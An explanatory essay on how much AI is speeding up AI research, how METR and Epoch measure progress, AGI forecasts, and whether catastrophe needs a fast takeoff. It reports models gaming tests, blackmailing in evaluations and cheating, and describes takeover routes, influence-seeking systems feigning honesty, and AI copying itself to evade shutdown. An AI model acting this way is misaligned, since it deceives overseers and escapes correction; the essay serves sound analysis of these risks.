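In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

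Research involves much more than code. The company later made a broader estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, though people still supervise that work.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth that large is possible only if the share started at 1 per cent or less.

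The companies report these figures about themselves, using definitions they chose. Tests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. In one such test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Real training runs have not sped up nearly this much, since the result depends on how inefficient the original code was, but the difference between the models is large.

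Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a more open-ended research problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

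The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20 per cent of the time.

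### How much faster progress has become

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, staff using the company's best internal model estimated around 12 times as much, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. People gave them in informal polls without much thought, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

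A better approach is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling of that pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of 1.7 times.

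The newest estimate comes from outside Anthropic, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the range widened to between 1.3 and 3 when METR allowed for other sources of uncertainty.

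METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but considered that number very uncertain. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

The estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. The case for a continuing acceleration therefore depends on a handful of models that few outsiders have been able to test. Such an acceleration would be compatible with Epoch AI's finding that the best public score has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, because one company's progress can speed up without the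 industry's best public models improving any faster.

METR also gives two reasons its estimate might be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster at these than at other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The estimate is still the best available, since METR saw the internal data and reached its own conclusions.

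Other work has become the bottleneck, which partly explains why the gain is no more than a doubling at a company whose AI writes most of the code. Anthropic found that engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, and that staff had far more new ideas than the company could pursue. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants.

Independent tests suggest that AI also lacks some of the judgement research needs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger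 models since.

METR's own tests support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's evaluations of public models in November. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers cannot easily train models for such work because nobody has an automatic test for whether a research question is worth asking.

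### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even when the number of human researchers, the training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Anthropic's speed-up does not show this, because the company was also adding staff and computers. To find out whether the feedback is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

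- **The returns to research effort, r.** They set this at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Historical data suggest that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. There is almost no direct evidence about it.

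The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

1 × 6.5 × (increase in research effort per point) > 1

A model one point better than the last would therefore have to raise the productivity of the company's research by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the present figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff had claimed. That works out to about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise in productivity. They think the staff's estimate was too high, so the real figure is probably below 9 per cent.

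The later claim of a 12-fold gain does not clearly pass this test, because it concerns newer models with higher scores and relies on people's own estimates of how fast they work. Research also needs compute for experiments, so total research effort grows by less than staff productivity.

The conclusion that the feedback is too weak depends heavily on the uncertain value of r. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold would fall to 7 per cent and the present 9 per cent would be enough. If research effort has instead grown fivefold each year, because companies now run so many coding agents, the threshold rises to more than 20 per cent. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

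There is better evidence that the feedback is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since GPT-2 could do hardly any useful research. A model that can complete a whole experiment saves more time than one that suggests a line of code. OpenAI has also greatly increased the compute it spends on internal coding, which suggests that it finds the newer models more valuable. The gain per point could therefore pass the threshold later, although it would fall again if people or experiments could not keep up.

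METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

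### Why one trend looks exponential and the other linear

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index are the two most common measures of general progress. To find a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then tests an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

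METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. A system with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so an employee who knows the project might need much less time.

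Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that.

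The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by around 14 or 15 points a year. The two trends look different mainly because they use different units. The table shows an imaginary series of models whose horizon doubles every four months while their index score rises by 14 points a year.

| Time | Horizon | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 140 |
| After 1 year | 8 hours | 154 |
| After 2 years | 64 hours | 168 |
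| After 3 years | 512 hours | 182 |

The horizon grows eightfold each year while the score rises by the same number of points each year, but both columns show the same steady progress. In this example, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.7 points on the index.

The index is roughly logarithmic: its score rises by about the same amount each time developers multiply compute or algorithmic efficiency by a given factor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, their figures imply a rise of about 17 points a year, close to what Epoch AI has measured. Steep exponential growth in horizons is therefore not evidence of an intelligence explosion. Acceleration would appear as shrinking doubling times or as larger yearly gains in the index.

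Even a change in doubling time can be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anthropic's models passed through this easier range between March 2024 and early 2025, which could account for part of the apparent acceleration in those months.

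The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In another note that month, METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If a model succeeds at most of the others, its time horizon is longer than nearly all the tasks, and a few results can change the estimate greatly. METR therefore regards measurements above 16 hours on these tasks as unreliable.

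Cheating makes a model's time horizon even harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks as intended. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

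The human times are also uncertain, because METR had to estimate some of them. In March 2026 METR calculated that correcting for errors in these times might lower the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by around 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so the trend seems more trustworthy than any single horizon. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, and this possibility remains untested.

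In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work requiring judgement. Better tests can extend the measurable range, but each one takes longer to calibrate because it requires paying people to spend days or weeks on every task.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters mean different things by it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. It defined AGI in its June 2026 report as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In one question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, a single system counts as "weakly general AI" if it passes a few specific tests, such as a school mathematics exam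 and an old video game. The site's question about the first general AI system also requires a robot to assemble a model car.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | AI matches the best human programmers | March 2027 in the story |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
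| Jack Clark (May 2026) | AI that could build its own successor alone | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |

Clark, of Anthropic, and the institute's experts could both be right. An AI system might be able to build its successor while it was still worse than a good professional in many other jobs, and the institute's definition would not count it as AGI until it matched professionals in all of them. The experts' date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. They gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent.

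AI has often progressed faster than experts expected. The institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters whether effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the experts gave this a 20 per cent chance and the superforecasters 8 per cent. Anthropic's estimated doubling came three years before that date, though it is smaller than the threefold increase in the question and concerns benchmark scores at one company.

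People who work closely with AI also disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected coding assistants to develop gradually into systems that do AI research alone, but they disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know more about unreleased work but also have a professional stake in its success. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

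The shortest timelines mostly come from extending current trends. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or companies could stop. The extrapolation assumes that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to choosing research directions, and that nobody slows down. During METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

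### How *AI 2027* has fared

Unlike most accounts of AI takeover, the scenario gives dates that people can check. In it, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. Systems as good as the best programmers appear in March, and systems better than any human AI researcher follow later that year.

Mowshowitz thinks the real speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule, because the scenario's figures cover only progress in algorithms, while METR measured the improvement in whole models, which also comes from compute. Suppose compute used to account for half of the improvement and still contributes at the same rate. For models to improve 1.9 times as fast, algorithmic progress must then be about 2.8 times as fast, which is close to the scenario's figure for January. But at the low end of METR's range, where models improve only 1.3 times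 as fast, algorithmic progress would be 1.6 times as fast, and the real speed-up would be behind the scenario's schedule.

Ramez Naam judges the *AI 2027* scenario much less favourably in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares it with OpenAI and Google data on work inside the companies, where tasks are messier than in benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He thinks forecasts based on benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

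Four months is a short period, and Naam had little comparable information from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. Both findings could be correct. AI may be improving very quickly at well-defined tasks, which raises benchmark scores and speeds up part of the research, while improving slowly at the rest. *AI 2027* would then be right about the early speed-up but would predict too early a date for AI to do the research without people.

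The scenario's boldest predictions cannot be tested yet. It could describe 2026 well and still be wrong about 2027, when its AI systems take over the research completely. Even if it is right about the pace of research, that would be little evidence about whether AI systems would then turn against people. If no AI system can match the best human programmers by the end of March 2027, the scenario will have missed the date on which the rest of its timetable depends.

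## Does the danger depend on a fast takeoff?

Many critics of AI risk direct their arguments at the intelligence explosion. If an explosion is unlikely, they reason, then so is a catastrophe. That conclusion needs a further premise, that AI would be fairly safe if it improved slowly:

P(catastrophe) = P(fast) × P(catastrophe, given fast) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe, given slow)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a fast takeoff is 10 per cent, and that catastrophe would follow in 40 per cent of fast takeoffs and 5 per cent of slow ones. The total chance of catastrophe is then 8.5 per cent, and slow takeoffs account for more than half of it. If Thorstad's case against explosive growth convinced everyone that a fast takeoff was impossible, the total would fall only to 5 per cent. We can infer "no catastrophe" from "no explosion" only if the danger in a slow takeoff is close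 to zero.

### What speed adds to the danger

A fast takeoff gives people less warning. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave before stronger ones do, but this warning helps little if the stronger systems arrive a few weeks later.

A fast takeoff also leaves less time to correct mistakes. If AI improves at ten times today's pace and a government needs 18 months to write and enforce a safety rule, AI will advance in that time as much as it would in 15 years at today's pace. The rule may then apply to systems that nobody uses any more.

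Finally, speed can turn a small lead into a decisive one. A company six months ahead of its rivals has a modest advantage today. If it automates its research and progress becomes ten times as fast, its rivals could be five years of progress behind, at today's pace, by the time they automate theirs. The company, or an AI system it could not control, might then be able to overpower them.

These effects matter much more on some routes to catastrophe than on others.

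| Route | Is a fast takeoff necessary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one system | Close to necessary | The system has to overpower people and rival AI systems. In a slow takeoff its rivals would probably be almost as capable, though it might still win by stealth |
| Takeover by many systems | No, but it makes this worse | Systems of similar ability could seize power together. Speed gives people less time to discover that the systems share a fault |
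| Human-led seizure of power | No, but it makes this worse | A ruler could replace soldiers and officials over many years. A fast takeoff could also give a small group systems that nobody else can match |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, and speed is mostly irrelevant | Institutions replace people step by step. Faster progress would leave less time to resist |
| Misuse | No, but it makes this worse | An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare defences |

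Misuse does not require AGI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment with an AI system built to design medicines. After a simple change of purpose, the system generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. The example shows that misuse can happen without a takeoff, but not that it could end humanity, because these were only designs and a chemical attack would leave most of the world untouched.

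### A large speed-up without an explosion

Progress could also become much faster without runaway acceleration. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, illustrates this by comparing a normal AI company with a slower one and with a fully automated one, whose staff think so quickly that they do 50 years of work in the same period. Most people would expect the slow company to fall far behind the normal one. Anyone who expects this but doubts that the automated company would pull far ahead has to explain why extra labour stops helping at roughly today's level. A shortage of compute could explain it, since the automated company's computers would run no faster than anyone else's.

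The standard model shows how large such a speed-up could be when r, the returns to research effort, is below 1. Suppose human researchers double the efficiency of AI software every six months. A company then automates its research, and the next doubling takes a tenth of the time, 18 days. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so progress slows from the start. Even so, the company completes seven doublings in just over a year, which would have taken people three and a half years. By then research is only 1.25 times as fast as before automation, and the second year yields about as much progress as a year of human research.

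The result depends heavily on the initial jump. The table shows progress in the first year after automation, measured in years at the old pace, if compute stays fixed and AI researchers do not duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 10 years |
| 30-fold | 2.3 years | 5.2 years | 30 years |

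Nobody has measured the initial jump in pace, and a lack of compute for experiments could keep it small. But compute is growing, and more computers can run more AI researchers, so the faster pace can last. Forethought's calculator for the speed-up assumes that compute will keep growing at a constant rate.

In the long run, software efficiency grows at r times the rate of research effort. Suppose the human workforce doubles every year and r is 0.7. Efficiency then doubles 0.7 times a year. After automation, research effort depends on both the amount of compute and the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If compute doubles every year and g is the number of times efficiency doubles, then

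g = 0.7 × (1 + g), so g ≈ 2.33

Progress would settle at about 3.3 times its old pace and stay there as long as compute kept doubling and no other bottleneck appeared.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. They warn against trusting the exact numbers. A tenfold jump at r = 0.7 also produces more than three years of progress in the first year, so if dangerous systems were only three years of research away when automation began, people would have about as little time to prepare as in an explosion.

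### Christiano's slow catastrophe

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes in two parts how humanity could lose control even if AI improved over many years and people used it throughout the economy.

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count crime reports, so it can train an AI system to reduce them. The system may learn to prevent crimes, but it may also learn to discourage victims from reporting them. Similarly, investors might pay for advisers who are good at convincing them that their money is making a difference. At first people correct the measures themselves, but as the systems become more complicated, people need AI to make the corrections, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure.

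There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do become richer for a while, and experts disagree about whether AI companies are any worse than ordinary ones that lobby against the public interest. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually human intentions have little effect on where society goes, much as in gradual disempowerment.

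The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training selects behaviours that score well from an enormous number of possibilities. A system that wanted influence would have a reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. If developers favoured systems that seemed honest, seeming honest would become the best way to gain influence.

Early failures might be obvious, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. People would fix these problems, but if they did so efficiently, they might never have a medium-sized disaster that led them to take more expensive precautions. Meanwhile, they would come to depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war or cyberattack could then start a chain of failures. The systems would not need to plan this together, because each would lose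 its reason to behave once people could no longer punish it. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

A slow takeoff can therefore end in a sudden loss of control. Christiano thinks faster progress would make all this worse, but he would be frightened even with several years to prepare. A slow takeoff, unlike a fast one, also gives AI systems a long period in which people willingly put them in charge of important work.

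The first part of the story extends a familiar problem, since officials already manipulate crime figures and companies already mislead customers. It is less clear why people would lose the ability to correct it. The second part depends on how often training produces systems that seek influence, which Christiano says he does not know. Such systems could be common, because influence would be useful for many different goals. But developers change their systems gradually, so a system might acquire decent goals before it was clever enough to pretend to have them. His story shows that a catastrophe does not logically require a fast takeoff, but it gives little guidance on how likely a slow one is.

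### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that people will have time to adapt. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and will transform society over decades. They put electricity and the internet in the same category.

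"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. A company can invent a method quickly, but hospitals, factories and governments have to reorganise their work before the method changes much. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

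Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which did not help it spot cases that doctors had not yet noticed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not let them learn from millions of real crashes.

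Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, but their main argument would hold even if one occurred. They say that however quickly AI methods improved, most benefits and risks would arise when people deployed the systems. People could therefore prevent a catastrophe by limiting the power they give AI, even if they could not perfect its goals. They could restrict each system's permissions, monitor its actions and install automatic cut-offs like those stock markets introduced after a sudden crash in 2010.

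Companies would often have a commercial reason to do this. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the AI that turns the world into paperclips, arguing that a robot that ignored traffic laws or stole when sent to buy paperclips would never get a more important job. They expect that a system that only pretended to be safe would be harder to detect, but they regard this as an engineering problem. They note that developers can use other AI systems to look for deception and can examine a model's internal workings.

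They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. The distinction is useful, but it does not make the risk small, because research could also show that the danger is real, as better measurements could have done for the asteroid.

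Slow adoption is a strong argument against the idea that a clever new model would transform the whole economy within months. It offers less protection inside AI companies, which can put their own models to work immediately. Anthropic, for example, did not need a regulator's approval before Claude wrote most of its code. A system that is dangerous to its developers could therefore have access to valuable computers and research long before the rest of the world adopted it.

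Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. This is a large omission because armed forces that no longer need human soldiers are central to both AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment. They acknowledge that if a person has to approve every decision, the approval tends to become a formality or the company loses to a less careful competitor. They think audits and monitoring can avoid this problem, partly because they do not expect AI to be much more capable than people who use AI.

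The AI Futures Project disputes that last point. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it rejects six of their claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. If an AI system could do better alone than with human help, its human supervisor might not understand its actions well enough to object. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also criticises their essay and warns that superintelligent AI could bring tremendous changes. Such changes could be slow and still be unlike earlier ones. Electricity, for example, spread over decades but could never replace the people who managed it.

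### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson discussed whether AI was a normal technology. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that May in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). They said that slow adoption does not protect people from misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

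Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism about misuse on a different argument, about the balance between attack and defence. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these tools, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The early internet is a less reassuring example, because 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that lack good defences.

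They still oppose strict limits on who can use advanced models, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They would rather make society harder to damage, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find security flaws. But they admit that the American government has done little of this work. A slow takeoff would help only if governments used the extra time to prepare.

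The day after that reply appeared, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they found the claim misleading because the prompt was many thousands of lines long and Google had not released the code. But they accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This does not contradict their view of adoption, but it means people may check a system's work less often once they have adopted it.

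### Would people stop in time?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the long path from a new capability to its effects on society gives people "many points of leverage". Other critics apply the same idea to superintelligence. They argue that before it could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of its electricity and chips, automate the economy, let it access dangerous weapons and fail to turn it off, and that they could decide to stop at each point.

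Swoboda and colleagues trace this argument to several critics. The psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer by saying that people should not build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would protect people as long as it depended on them, just as people have reason to protect the plants that supply their oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested that people would notice the danger and switch the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he worries more about malicious users than about a superintelligence.

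Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later opportunities would help much. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off. This objection follows largely from the definition of superintelligence. It applies much less to the weaker systems that would exist for years in a slow takeoff, many of which people could still turn off.

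They consider deciding not to build a superintelligence more promising, but this requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict. When the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and several rivals supported the call. This suggests that attitudes have changed, though supporting a slowdown is easier than carrying one out while competitors continue.

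Having more opportunities to stop the danger helps less if the same cause makes people miss them. If people had five opportunities, and an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each, they would miss all five only about 3 per cent of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a fear of a rival country that made a government ignore the first warning could also make it ignore the other four.

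Gradual progress also makes it harder to tell which opportunity to reverse course is the last. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". Each step towards that point might have looked reversible, but the AI systems together would be far more powerful than people and would be doing nearly all the work. If they did not want the change reversed, people would have no other workforce to do it with.

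## Does a missing mechanism count against the risk?

Every route to catastrophe described so far has at least one step that nobody can specify with confidence. Critics count these gaps against the conclusion, which is usually good practice. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse, people can check the claim when the engineer says which part will fail and under what load, but not when the engineer says only that the bridge is bound to fall somehow.

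Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. They want a theory that also makes predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, so that observations could count against it, but they do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only predictions concern future superintelligences.

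In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite behaviour in existing systems that they see as signs of alien drives. Some models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or fed users' delusions, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, and that such behaviour is rare in chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training makes a chatbot sound friendly, so its friendliness reveals little about its aims. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

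Barnett and colleagues also reject the analogy with evolution that supports the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream, and that the results of AI training are just as unpredictable. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which hold far less information than a brain, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like an upbringing, which usually produces the intended values.

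The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because we have long experience of colleagues and none of AI systems far more capable than people. The complaint is also partly inconsistent, because Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable but also argue that it would most naturally predict AI systems caught plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever see. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and then declared this compatible with their theory. This objection is more persuasive, because a theory that fits every result gains no support from any of them.

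If a claim is hard to test, people should be less confident that it is true and less confident that it is false. The objection therefore greatly weakens the near-certainty in the book's title, but it weakens an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent much less. Confident optimists have a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues point out that developers made models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by fixing problems as they appeared, but none of those models was powerful enough to resist being fixed.

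### Predicting the winner without the moves

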